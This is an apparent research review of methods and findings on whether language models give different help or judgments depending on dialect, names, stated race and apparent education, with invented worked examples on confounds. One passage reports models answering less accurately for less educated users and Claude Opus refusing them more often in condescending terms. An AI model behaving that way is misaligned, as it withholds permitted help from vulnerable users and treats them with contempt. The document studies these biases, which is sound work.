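All the callers used the same script, but listeners inferred more than race from their voices. Gaertner played recordings to college students, who almost always identified the caller's race correctly. They also thought the white callers had some college education and the Black callers had only finished high school. They placed the white callers in a higher social class and found them more reliable and sincere. They found the Black callers more courteous and friendly, and less hostile, anxious and quick-tempered.

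These impressions could have affected help in opposite directions, so the 20-point gap may overstate or understate the effect of race alone. Gaertner acknowledged that the class difference was a confound, though he thought it might reflect the real social positions of Black and white Americans. The experiment also used only one caller for each combination of race and sex, so a quirk of one actor's delivery would look like an effect of race. Every helper was white, so the experiment, like the one with résumés, did not measure similarity.

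### Matched guises

Sociolinguists use the matched-guise method to control for differences between individual voices. The same speaker can record a passage in two languages or dialects, and listeners judge the character of each supposed speaker. Dialect carries social meaning even when the speaker is the same. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment by King and colleagues in which listeners found a Black speaker giving an alibi more criminal, more working-class, less educated, less comprehensible and less trustworthy when he used AAVE than when he used standard English.

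Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method to text. They placed a tweet, and then a standard English text, in a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared how likely a language model was to continue each with adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now outdated.

Although none of the prompts mentioned race, the models associated AAVE with adjectives such as "dirty", "rude" and "ignorant", and with less prestigious jobs. When a defendant's tweet was the only evidence in an imaginary trial, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used AAVE and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English.

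One set of texts paired 2,019 tweets in AAVE with their translations into standard English, so the meanings matched. The other set contained unrelated tweets in the two dialects. Unrelated tweets are more realistic because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things, but the topic, as well as the dialect, can then affect the model's answer.

| Judgement by the models | Matched meaning: AAVE / standard | Unmatched meaning: AAVE / standard |
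|---|---|---|
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 67.6% / 59.1% | 70.9% / 68.2% |
| Death sentence for murder | 27.3% / 24.3% | 28.4% / 19.9% |
| Low IQ | 65.2% / 60.5% | 70.7% / 59.9% |

The dialect gap has the same direction throughout, but its size depends on the texts. The gap in convictions falls from 8.5 points with texts matched in meaning to 2.7 with unmatched texts, while the gap in death sentences rises from 3.0 to 8.5. In a helping test, unmatched messages would also describe different problems, so any difference in help could reflect what people asked for rather than their dialect. Matching the meaning removes that explanation, but it doesn't equalise formality or apparent education.

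### Would any nonstandard writing do?

A model might respond negatively to AAVE only because it departs from standard English, so Hofmann and colleagues compared it with other nonstandard writing. Their score measured how much more strongly a text evoked stereotypes about African Americans than its standard English version did, with zero meaning no difference. The stereotypes came from a 1933 study.

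Stories translated into AAVE scored 0.029 on average. The same stories scored 0.015 in Appalachian English and 0.006 in Indian English, which chance could easily produce. The researchers also garbled standard English tweets by changing, deleting or inserting characters and words. These scored 0.048, compared with 0.097 for the AAVE tweets. An invented error, "he am going", had no detectable effect.

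So deviation from the standard was not enough to produce the full effect. The models also did not simply fail to understand AAVE. GPT-2's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts a text, averaged 882 on garbled tweets and 339 on AAVE tweets. If a model responded worse to writing the less it resembled the model's own, garbled text should have done worst. This bears only partly on whether models help similar recipients more, because the test measured stereotyping rather than help, and perplexity is only a rough measure of stylistic distance.

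The checks leave much unresolved. Hofmann and colleagues ran them only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which were already old. For T5, none of the three dialects scored reliably above zero in the stories. Garbled tweets still produced about half the effect of AAVE. The score was based on stereotypes about African Americans, so it could have missed a different kind of penalty applied equally to all nonstandard writing.

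More importantly for a helping test, nobody matched the comparison texts with the AAVE texts on how educated the writer seemed. Appalachian English comes closest, but Hofmann and colleagues note that it shares grammatical features and some stereotypes with AAVE, including a supposed lack of intelligence. Its smaller effect could come from those shared features or from an impression of low education.

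The amount of dialect matters as well. Sentences with at least three AAVE features scored 0.069, compared with 0.029 for sentences with one. Among individual features, habitual "be" scored 0.111, while the missing "-s" in "she sing" scored only 0.013. Two experiments described as using AAVE may therefore have used very different amounts of it.

Later work found similar associations with dialects that do not mark a racial group. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) used 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated the texts into standard German, and a native speaker checked and corrected every translation. The researchers then gave ten models both versions of a passage, presented as the work of two writers, and asked the models to match adjectives or decisions to the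 writers.

In one task, the model had to assign one writer to a job such as farmworker and the other to a job such as psychiatrist. Bui and colleagues scored the choices from −1 to 1, where 1 meant that the model always followed the stereotype. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the decisions about education, which means it followed the stereotype more than 95 times in 100. The models also linked dialect with carelessness and rural life. Garbled standard German again produced weaker associations than dialect on every trait except friendliness.

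The results for friendliness were mixed. German survey respondents tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, and the models' decisions matched this view. But when the models assigned adjectives, most of the significant results linked dialect with unfriendliness. A recipient who writes in dialect, like Gaertner's callers, may seem both less educated and more likeable, and these impressions could offset each other in a measure of help.

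These scores need some caution because the models had to assign each job to one writer, so a slight but consistent preference can produce a score close to 1. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets with the same meaning in AAVE and standard English, either separately or together, and found more bias when they were rated together. A test that makes a model divide help between two recipients may therefore show a larger gap than one that sends each request in a fresh conversation.

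### The same complaint in 36 styles

If apparent education is the main worry, an experimenter can vary it without using a dialect. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) did this with real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and did not vary race either. The AI systems decided what a bank should do for the person complaining, so the study's outcome is closer to help than a list of adjectives is.

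GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Both models had instructions to keep every fact. Each then judged its own rewrites, choosing between no action (0), a correction without payment (1) and compensation (2). A third system, Jev, judged both sets on the same scale and gave a probability for each option. After exploring 2,000 complaints, Priest tested preregistered predictions once on 1,000 new ones (72,000 rewrites).

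Messages written in older, college-educated or better-off styles received slightly more generous decisions. Nine of the 12 preregistered comparisons supported this pattern, and the kind of place associated with a style had no detectable effect. On the new complaints, the largest gap in compensation rates in any system was 0.47 percentage points, in GPT-4o-mini, in favour of college-educated styles. Because compensation was rare, this meant that messages in high-school styles were compensated about 5 per cent less often than those in college-educated styles.

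Small gaps would mean little if the systems had ignored the complaints. Priest therefore edited the facts of 200 complaints as a positive control, a test in which the answer should change. One edit added a documented bank error that had cost the writer money. Another made the problem the writer's own fault or the result of terms the writer had agreed to.

| System | Stronger facts, change in decision (0–2 scale) | Weaker facts, change in decision | Range between the edits as a multiple of the largest style gap |
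|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.17 | −0.41 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.89 | −0.39 | 387 |
| Jev | +0.76 | −0.30 | 75 |

All three systems easily passed the preregistered threshold, which was a multiple of five. However, the edits that weakened the facts also made the writer seem less confident and coherent.

A third edit, which Priest treated as exploratory, multiplied every dollar amount by ten, or added a loss of $2,000 if the complaint mentioned no amount. The edit raised Jev's probability of compensation by 4 percentage points and the GPT models' rates by 6 to 12 points. Of the three edits, this one comes closest to varying need, so need seems to have mattered more than style, but much less than whether the bank was at fault. GPT-4o-mini's compensation rates under the stronger and weaker facts differed by 91.5 points.

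The rewrites mainly changed vocabulary, formality and grammar, and barely affected the measured content, such as the severity of the harm. GPT-4o-mini's education gap was clear where Jev could recognise the intended education level and close to zero where it could not. When asked to guess education levels, GPT-4o-mini labelled 92 per cent of the rewrites as college-educated, so the style affected its decisions even though its stated guesses hardly varied.

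Priest also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every version of 500 complaints in one plain style before the decision. As predicted, this cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94 per cent and its status gap by 87 per cent. A repeat with fresh decisions on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm the reduction. The same rewriting reversed Jev's age and education gaps, so converting every request to standard English would not be a safe way to remove the effects of style.

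The results show that signs of education and class in a person's writing can affect help even when the writing contains no dialect and the facts barely change. AAVE could likewise affect help by changing how educated the writer seems, regardless of what race the model infers. As with the Chilean surnames, the effect may differ in size for open requests for advice, because Priest's prompt gave explicit criteria and stated that only about 3 per cent of complaints led to compensation.

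Individual decisions varied more than the group averages suggest. Two styles of the same complaint led to different compensation decisions 3.8 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3 per cent with GPT-5-mini. For Jev, Priest estimated that style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for 1.6 per cent of the variation between versions of a complaint, and the choice of rewriting model for 47 per cent.

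### Is the translation sound?

An experimenter who needs hundreds of requests in AAVE will probably ask a model to write them, and any changes the model makes besides dialect then become part of the cue. The model can lose facts even under strict instructions. In Priest's audit, Claude Opus 5.5 found a change that could affect the decision in 3.3 per cent of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 found one in 11.7 per cent, but they rarely flagged the same rewrites. Excluding the flagged rewrites left the group gaps essentially unchanged. However, the audit covered only 40 complaints, and a lost deadline or sum of money could matter more in a request for urgent help.

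A translator can also produce a caricature. Hofmann and colleagues note that the web text used to train language models includes "Mock Ebonics", which parodies speakers of AAVE. A model that has learned from these parodies may pack a short message with slang and dialect features. The test could then measure how the tested model responds to a joke or a stereotype.

Native speakers can catch some of these problems. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports a test in which native speakers compared a model's AAVE versions of 100 standard English sentences with those of an existing converter. They preferred the model's versions 74 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the criterion, but rated the two converters almost equally for realism, at 7.97 and 7.62 out of 10. The criteria covered fluency, coherence, ease of understanding and overall quality, and a translation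 can do well on all of them while leaving out a fact.

The review form for *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) comes closer to what a helping test needs. Annotators see an original tweet in AAVE, its standard English translation and a translation back into AAVE. They judge whether the meaning and sentiment have survived and whether the AAVE sounds natural. They also report whether they speak AAVE and which region's variety they know best. A helping test should also include a question about whether both versions sound equally urgent.

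Even native speakers are an imperfect standard. Black American annotators for *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) tended to say that real people's tweets did not sound like something a Black American would say, but accepted model-written continuations of those tweets. Text can evidently match people's expectations of a dialect better than real usage does. Caricature is even harder to judge. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), annotators largely agreed on whether a text sounded like a native speaker's (0.619 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but agreed no more than chance on whether it was stereotyped (−0.021). An average caricature score would hide that disagreement, so researchers should report the individual ratings.

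It may be safer to start with requests that AAVE speakers wrote and translate them into standard English, as in the matched tweets. The dialect is then authentic, and any awkwardness from translation is in the standard English version. Priest's audit offers a little support for this approach. At least one auditor flagged 6.5 per cent of the rewrites in plain standard English, compared with 13.2 per cent of those in the 36 styles, though none of these texts involved a dialect.

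A message in mainstream American English doesn't signal a white writer, however good the translation. Annotators for *My LLM might Mimic AAE* thought such a message could also come from a Black American, and many people use both mainstream English and AAVE. The names Emily and Lakisha suggest a white person and a Black person, but a dialect test compares a message that suggests a Black writer with one that gives little indication of race. This may be one reason why results from AAVE agree less with results from other cues of Black identity than those results agree with one another.

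## Can perceived need or competence pass for a preference for similar recipients?

A name or dialect can change how well off, educated or old a recipient seems, and each of these impressions can change how badly the recipient seems to need help. Apparent need is the most damaging confound in a helping test because concern for others should respond to it. If a cue varies similarity and also makes one recipient seem needier, the concern hypothesis predicts more help for that recipient, so a difference in help can't show whether the model responded to similarity or to need.

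A reader who guesses that Lakisha has less money than Emily may reasonably think that losing the deposit would hurt Lakisha more. A model that made the same guess and helped strictly according to need would write Lakisha the more thorough answer, even if it had no preference about whom it helped.

The effect of apparent competence is harder to predict. A tenant who seems capable may get less explanation because she appears to need less, or a fuller answer because she appears able to follow it.

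### Two invented cases

Suppose that raters score each answer from 0 to 100 for practical use, and that a cue makes one tenant resemble the helper more than another does. The model really does favour similar recipients, by 8 points. But the cue also makes the similar tenant seem better off, which lowers her apparent need by half a unit, and each unit of need is worth 16 points of help. The attribute formula gives

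ΔH = 8 + (−0.5 × 16) = 8 − 8 = 0.

The experimenter finds no gap and wrongly reports that similarity makes no difference. If each unit of need were worth 20 points, the result would be −2, and a model that favours similar recipients would appear to favour dissimilar ones.

Now suppose that similarity has no effect at all and that both tenants seem equally needy. The cue makes the similar tenant seem 0.4 units more competent, and each unit of competence adds 10 points:

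ΔH = 0 + (0.4 × 10) = 4.

This time the experimenter reports a preference that doesn't exist. Sending the message ten thousand more times wouldn't correct either mistake, because repetition only makes the estimates of 0 and 4 more precise.

### Giving to hurricane victims

In *What Determines Giving to Hurricane Katrina Victims?*, the economists Fong and Luttmer (2008) tried to separate these influences in people. They showed 1,343 American adults a slide show about one of two small cities that the 2005 hurricane had damaged. The photographs showed mostly Black or mostly white victims and were matched as closely as possible on age, gender, number of people, background and emotional tone. Because the backgrounds still differed, other respondents saw the same pictures with the people filled in as blue shapes. Any gap in responses between the two blue sets had to come from the backgrounds, so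 the researchers could subtract it.

A recorded commentary separately varied other facts, such as whether the city was poor and whether its residents had prepared for hurricanes or helped one another. Respondents then divided $100 between themselves and the local branch of Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity. They knew that one decision in ten would be carried out with real money.

In the main version of the experiment, respondents gave an average of $66.3 after seeing Black victims and $64.7 after seeing white ones. With the blue shapes, the averages were $65.6 and $63.9. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves an effect of race of −$0.1. A larger analysis with statistical controls estimated the effect at −$2.2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −$10 to $5, so a moderate bias remains possible. Respondents had clearly noticed the photographs, which moved their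 estimates of the recipients' racial make-up by 16.3 percentage points.

Need had a clearer effect, with respondents giving about $4 more when the commentary presented the city as economically disadvantaged. Statements meant to make the victims seem more deserving had no detectable effect on donations, but they did raise support for government spending on the victims. A researcher's conclusion about worthiness would therefore depend on which of these outcomes they measured.

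Even in this careful design, describing the city as disadvantaged also made respondents think that more of the recipients were Black, by 4.9 points on the same measure of racial make-up. This did little to distort the results, since race had little average effect on giving, but it shows that a statement about need can also change beliefs about recipients' race. Fong and Luttmer also left out of their measure of worthiness whether many residents had lived on government benefits, because this could make people seem both less deserving and more needy.

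Unlike most audit studies, this one recorded who the helpers were. Whether respondents shared a race with the victims did not reliably predict giving, but how close they felt to their own racial or ethnic group, which they had reported before the experiment, did. White respondents who felt close to their group gave $16.7 less when the victims were Black, and those who did not feel close gave $13.0 more. Black respondents showed the corresponding pattern, but only about a tenth of them did not feel close to their group, so the estimate for that subgroup rests on about 20 people.

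The near-zero average therefore hid two opposite effects, much as need hid similarity in the invented case. The result also counts against treating shared race as similarity, because the match mattered only in combination with how the helper felt about the group. However, that feeling was not assigned at random, so something correlated with it could be the real cause.

In *Do Race and Fairness Matter in Generosity?* (Fong and Luttmer, 2009), respondents seemed to rate recipients of their own race as more worthy, and they gave more to recipients whom the experimenters described as more worthy. These findings suggest that recipients of the same race should have received more, but race again made no significant difference. Fong and Luttmer interpret this as people overcoming their bias when giving. The difference in perceived worthiness may also have been too small to detectably affect donations,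 or another attribute may have offset its effect.

### Pain ratings and opioids

Pain treatment is a useful test here because a model can both report how much need it perceives and decide how much help to give. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models. Some ran at more than one setting, for a total of 24 configurations. Each model played a physician, rated a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The cases were identical except for a label or name that signaled the patient's race and sex. The names in six of the cases included Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington.

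None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. The most informative results come from 50 cases a clinician had written for an earlier dataset. In 237 of the 238 comparisons of pain ratings on those cases, the difference was equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The results for opioid decisions were less precise, and the data could not exclude gaps of up to about 16 percentage points. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction applied within each configuration. All six involved explicit labels, and in each the Black patient got a higher pain rating or more opioid treatment.

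In the formula's terms, the labels and names hardly changed apparent need. But the cases described symptoms and circumstances in detail, and on the clinician-written set the clinical details explained 79 to 99 per cent of the variation in ratings. A model reading our tenant's message would have to guess far more. The audit used a single rigid answer format, and Young and Matthews describe their analyses as exploratory. Like the résumé experiment, the audit did not test similarity.

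Changing the patient's identity altered the answers about as often as repeating the same question did. When names were the cue, Gemma 3 12B rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's, but this apparent pattern depended on a single name. The average gap was 0.133 points compared with Greg Baker but only 0.010 compared with Todd Walsh, the other white man.

In an abandoned pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models repeated the rating every time, and the others did so in 83.3 and 60.8 per cent of responses. Young and Matthews removed the rating because a copied number can't reveal a bias. That copying could be an advantage in a helping test, which measures help rather than perceived need. An explicit statement of need may hold the model's impression of need steady while the amount of help can still vary.

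### Empathy towards people in distress

Need can also differ between groups without anyone manipulating it. In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 reply to Reddit posts from people seeking mental-health support. GPT-4 also guessed each poster's race from the post, and a trained classifier scored the replies for empathy. Replies to posters GPT-4 guessed were Black scored lower than replies to those whose race it couldn't guess, by 2 to 13 per cent according to the paper's abstract.

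Those groups of posters had written different posts, perhaps about different troubles. On Reddit, posts by apparently Black users drew an average of 17.27 human replies, compared with 5.64 for posts by apparently white users, which may reflect a difference in subject or severity. Such a difference could also affect the tone of the replies.

Gabriel and colleagues also ran a test that kept the writer's problem the same. They took 11 posts that didn't reveal the writer's identity and added a clue, either stated ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or implied. GPT-4's empathy scores averaged 0.50 across the four versions with a Black writer and 0.51 across the four with a white writer. People who replied to the same posts averaged 0.41 and 0.46.

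The gap was large in real posts and tiny in rewritten ones, as we would expect if much of the original gap came from the posts' content. But eleven posts are too few to rule out a racial gap of a few per cent. It is harder to explain by content alone why the differences between groups were no longer significant when the prompt told GPT-4 to take the poster's race, gender and age into account.

The model is long out of date. The pain audit, from a neighbouring field, is newer and also found little effect of identity when the case stayed the same, but rating pain is different from giving comfort. Comfort scores may also depend on who gives them. In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), non-white participants rated replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.81 on average, and white participants rated them at 3.53. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study that relies on a few raters should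 still check whether scores vary with the rater's identity.

### Worse answers for users who seem less educated

The best-known evidence on competence comes from Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education than with no biography. They were also less accurate for non-native speakers of English. On 1,000 science questions, the drops in accuracy were smaller, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users could have been due to chance.

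Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.61 per cent when it was given no user biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74 per cent of Claude's responses to less educated users. In some refusals, Claude told users that a question was outside their experience. This is consistent with Claude responding to users' apparent competence, although a model's stated reason for an answer is weak evidence of what caused it.

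The accuracy gap could be mistaken for a preference for similar users, because an educated native speaker writes more like a chatbot and may be closer to its assumed user. Education and fluency change both similarity and apparent competence, so the biographies can't show which accounts for the gap. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledged that many of the biographies were model-written caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect.

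*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used a model to translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. The researchers gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and scored the translations on several aspects of fluency, such as organisation, vocabulary and spelling. A one-point improvement in one aspect, on a four-point scale, went with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. By comparison, a model ten times larger gave answers about 0.21 points better.

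This suggests that less fluent users can still get poorer answers, although it was not a repeat of the test with biographies. Part of the reason may be the request rather than the user, since one of the scores covered how fully the request developed its ideas, and a vague request gives any helper less to work with. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings, better vocabulary and spelling still went with better answers, but better grammar went with slightly worse ones. The quality scores came from another model and correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.55).

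Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for an internal estimate of the user's expertise in three small models. They compared the models' internal activity for statements such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" with their activity for statements by experts, then shifted the models' activity along this difference. Shifting it towards expertise made the answers harder to read, and shifting it the other way made them easier.

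Demographic labels also changed the internal estimate, but not consistently. The smallest model's estimates were higher for white and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while a larger model from the same family produced high estimates for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender but did change with income. A cue can therefore change apparent competence without visibly changing the answer, just as it can change apparent status without changing a decision. All three models were old by 2026, so the rankings matter less than the method.

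### When is a simpler answer worse?

Suppose a model gives Emily 300 words on tenancy law and gives Lakisha 120 plain words telling her to photograph the flat and ask for the deposit in writing. Lakisha may have received less help, or help she can use more easily. Which of these the researchers find depends on what they measure.

| Outcome measure | How a shorter, plainer answer scores | What the measure can miss |
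|---|---|---|
| Number of words | Lower | Repetition and padding in the longer answer |
| Reading level | Lower | Whether the advice is correct |
| Correctness and completeness, against a fixed list | The same, unless it gets something wrong or leaves it out | Whether the recipient can follow it |
| What a reader can do after reading it | Possibly higher | Differences between the test reader and the real recipient |

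The results on multiple-choice questions are persuasive because the right answer is the same for every user, so a wrong answer can't be an adaptation to a less educated person. Differences in reading level are far less persuasive. In *ELI-Why* (2025), models wrote explanations for audiences with different levels of education, and those for more educated audiences had longer sentences and were harder to read. The models were following instructions, so a lower reading level is not a sign of neglect.

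An answer adapted to its reader can still have worse content. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) measures changes in readability and content quality separately. Instructing a model to adapt its style changed readability more than the paper's own method did, but on two of the three sets of questions it also made quality depend more on the user's identity. The paper's method still changed readability substantially, and it kept that dependence low. Fitting the wording to the reader therefore doesn't require worse content, and a helping test should score wording and content separately.

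An experimenter could list in advance what any good answer to the tenant must contain, such as the relevant deadline and the evidence to collect, and count how many of these items each answer includes. People with different levels of education could then read the answers and say what they would do next. If the answer to Lakisha contained fewer of the items and also left readers less sure what to do, we could call it poorer help without deciding how complex it should have been.

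### Varying similarity and need together

The usual way to separate the effects of similarity and stated need is a factorial test, which combines each level of one with each level of the other. The tenant has either two days or two months to leave, and either does or doesn't resemble the helper in a named respect, which gives four versions of the message. The table shows invented average scores for several possible results.

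| Dissimilar, low need | Similar, low need | Dissimilar, high need | Similar, high need | Simplest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | Only need matters |
| 40 | 48 | 40 | 48 | Only similarity matters |
| 40 | 48 | 60 | 68 | Both matter, independently |
| 40 | 42 | 60 | 74 | Similarity matters more when need is high |
| 40 | 48 | 60 | 60 | Similarity matters only when need is low |

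In the last two rows, the effect of similarity depends on need. Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it as

I = (similar − dissimilar, at high need) − (similar − dissimilar, at low need).

It is zero in the first three rows, +12 in the fourth and −8 in the last. The fourth row resembles the pattern for closeness that Cialdini and colleagues found in people. The last would be more reassuring, because it suggests that the model stops favoring similar recipients when someone is in serious trouble.

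In the third row, the dissimilar tenant in serious trouble scores 60 and the similar tenant in mild trouble scores 48. The model prefers similar recipients, but need outweighs that preference.

Even when the need is stated, one tenant may seem needier than the other, just as Crabtree and colleagues' respondents still read class into a name when they were told the person's education. If the cue still makes the similar tenant seem better off in all versions, it can hide a preference at both levels of need and produce the result in the first row of the table. A specific statement, such as "I have $40 left and nowhere to go on Friday", should leave less to guess than "I'm worried about money".

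The factorial test also helps here because it shows how strongly the model responds to need. If shortening the deadline from two months to two days adds 20 points, a cue could hide an 8-point preference only by lowering the similar tenant's apparent need by 40 per cent of the difference between those deadlines. An experimenter who asked about perceived need would probably notice this. A 1-point preference is much easier to hide because it would take a change of only 5 per cent. A gap that is small compared with the effect of need is therefore more suspect than a large one.

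### Interactions near the top of the scale

Even a clear interaction may come from the scale rather than the model. Suppose that similarity always adds 8 points, but no answer can score more than 100. At low need, the dissimilar tenant scores 60 and the similar one 68. At high need, the dissimilar tenant scores 95 and the similar one scores 100 instead of 103. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 5, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that high need weakens the preference.

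The pain audit had such a ceiling. On the clinician-written cases, 9 of the 17 configurations offered the white male patient an opioid at least 95 per cent of the time. They could hardly have offered it more often to anyone else, so the lack of a gap is weak evidence about whether they would favour another patient if the rates had room to rise.

Whether similarity and need interact can depend on the scale used to measure help, even before help rates reach 100 per cent. Suppose similarity raises the chance of help from 50 to 60 per cent at low need and from 90 to about 93 per cent at high need. The effect shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 3, which is an interaction, but the odds of getting help rise by half in both cases, so there is no interaction in odds. The experimenter can't tell from the data which scale is right, and should therefore choose one before the test and report all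 four averages.

Choosing a task in which even the neediest recipient gets well below the maximum makes a ceiling effect less likely, and using more than two levels of need makes one easier to detect, because help would flatten at the top. A ceiling can't explain a result in which the similar tenant gets more help at low need and the dissimilar tenant gets more at high need, because it can close a gap but can't reverse it.

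## Why do different cues for the same group give different results?

If a model treats Black and white recipients differently, every cue to a recipient's race should shift the amount of help in the same direction. An experimenter could sign the tenant's message Lakisha Washington, rewrite it in AAVE or state the tenant's race. The size of the effect could vary, because a name is a weaker clue than a statement. But if one cue increases help and another reduces it, at least one of them must be changing something besides the apparent group.

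*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different cues for the same group give the same results, using 14.8 million requests for advice. The users asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether someone, such as an employer who didn't pay overtime, was breaking the law. The researchers chose questions whose correct answer did not depend on race or gender, and the models had to reply with "Yes", "No" or a single number. The three models were Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, both small open-weight models, and GPT-5.2, then a frontier model, with its reasoning turned off.

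There were four types of cue. For names, a line before the question gave the user's name, such as Tyrone. The names came from three lists with little overlap, each with 50 names for every combination of race and gender. For explicit labels, a similar line gave the user's race and gender, such as Black male. For conversation histories, the question followed an earlier chat between a chatbot and a Black or white American. For dialect, GPT-5 nano translated the question into AAVE, and a native speaker checked all 546 translated components and corrected two.

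### Shifts from the no-cue answer

The models also answered every question without a cue, and Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the average answer without the cue from the average answer with it. Suppose a model recommends seeing a doctor about two days of weight loss in 60 per cent of its answers without a cue, and in 75 per cent when the user has a Black name. The shift for that question is +15 percentage points. Each cue produces thousands of these shifts, and the correlation between two cues' shifts shows whether the cues tend to move answers to the same questions in the same direction.

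| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names, same race | 0.99 |
| Two collections of conversation histories, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels, same race | 0.84 |
| Conversation histories and other types of cue, same race | 0.70 |
| AAVE and other types of cue, same race | 0.49 |
| All pairs of different cue types, same race | 0.66 |
| Black and white users, same cue | 0.98 |

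The last two rows show that the type of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. In a smaller sample of questions, GPT-5.2 answered yes to healthcare questions between 72.1 and 92.3 per cent of the time, depending on the cue or lack of one. Its average salary recommendation ranged from about $81,700 to $93,600. Repeating the same requests changed these averages far less.

The correlations depend on chance variation in the answers as well as on how similar the cues are. Every shift for a given question is measured from the same no-cue answer, which comes from three runs for the open-weight models and one for GPT-5.2. If that answer happens to be unusually low, every cue will seem to raise it, which pushes all the correlations up. Chance variation also pulls the AAVE correlations down, because there is only one AAVE translation of each question, while each figure for Black names averages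 over 100 names per list. Part of the difference between 0.99 and 0.49 may therefore come from the number of answers behind each figure.

### Gaps that change direction

To test for bias between groups, Tonneau and colleagues also divided the average outcome for Black users by the average outcome for white users. A ratio above 1 means more "yes" answers or higher salaries for Black users. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios across cues for each model and task.

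| Advice | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.993–1.077 | 0.983–1.025 | 1.001–1.075 |
| Legal | 0.959–1.024 | 0.950–1.000 | 0.984–1.063 |
| Salary | 0.999–1.018 | 0.994–1.015 | 0.920–1.006 |

In every cell except OLMo 2's healthcare advice, eight of the nine, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with 95 per cent confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight out of nine. A researcher using one cue could therefore report that GPT-5.2's legal advice favours Black users, while another using a different cue could report the reverse.

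Of the single-cue results for race, 32.4 per cent disagreed with the majority verdict in their cell, compared with 22.6 per cent for gender.

These counts make the cues seem to conflict somewhat more than they do. Two intervals can fail to overlap even if one of the ratios is practically 1. In Llama's legal advice, for example, the ratios ran from 0.950 to 1.000, so some cues indicated a disadvantage for Black users and others indicated almost no gap. The verdict for each cue could also be favouring Black users, favouring white users or no difference, so a cue that showed no gap counted as disagreeing with a majority that showed one. All the gaps were fairly small, with no ratio more than about 8 per cent from 1.

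Dialect disagreed with the majority result in six of the nine cells and conversation history in five, while names rarely did. But this comparison favors names, because three of the seven or eight results in each cell came from lists of names and so made up much of the majority. Weighting the results by their precision left the overall rate of disagreement unchanged, but this method gives little weight to dialect, which had 5,000 prompts or fewer per task compared with about a million for each list of names.

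### How often the model infers the group

The results may conflict because some cues barely signal race to the model. To test this, Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often the models guessed "Black" when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user. It also lists two features of the text.

| Cue | Average words | Reading level (US school grade) | Llama 3.1 guesses Black | OLMo 2 guesses Black | GPT-5.2 guesses Black |
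|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 6.1 | – | – | – |
| AAVE | 42 | 5.4 | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names | 48 | 7.2–7.3 | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Explicit label | 49 | 7.7 | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Conversation history | 182–288 | 10.6–11.2 | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Suppose inferring a Black user lowers a model's rate of "yes" answers by 5 points, and nothing else about the cue affects the rate. A label that leads the model to infer a Black user 99 per cent of the time would lower the rate by about 5 points, and a name that does so 10 per cent of the time would lower it by about half a point. Differences in signal strength can therefore explain why one cue produces a larger gap than another, but not why the gap reverses, since weakening a negative effect doesn't make it positive.

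In OLMo 2, a cue also changed the advice without any sign that the model had inferred the group. When forced to guess, the model never identified a user as Black from AAVE, but its dialect ratios were 1.08 for healthcare, 1.04 for legal advice and 0.92 for salary, the largest dialect gaps of the three models. A forced guess may not reveal everything a model uses when it gives advice, but the result fits a response to the wording better than a response to race.

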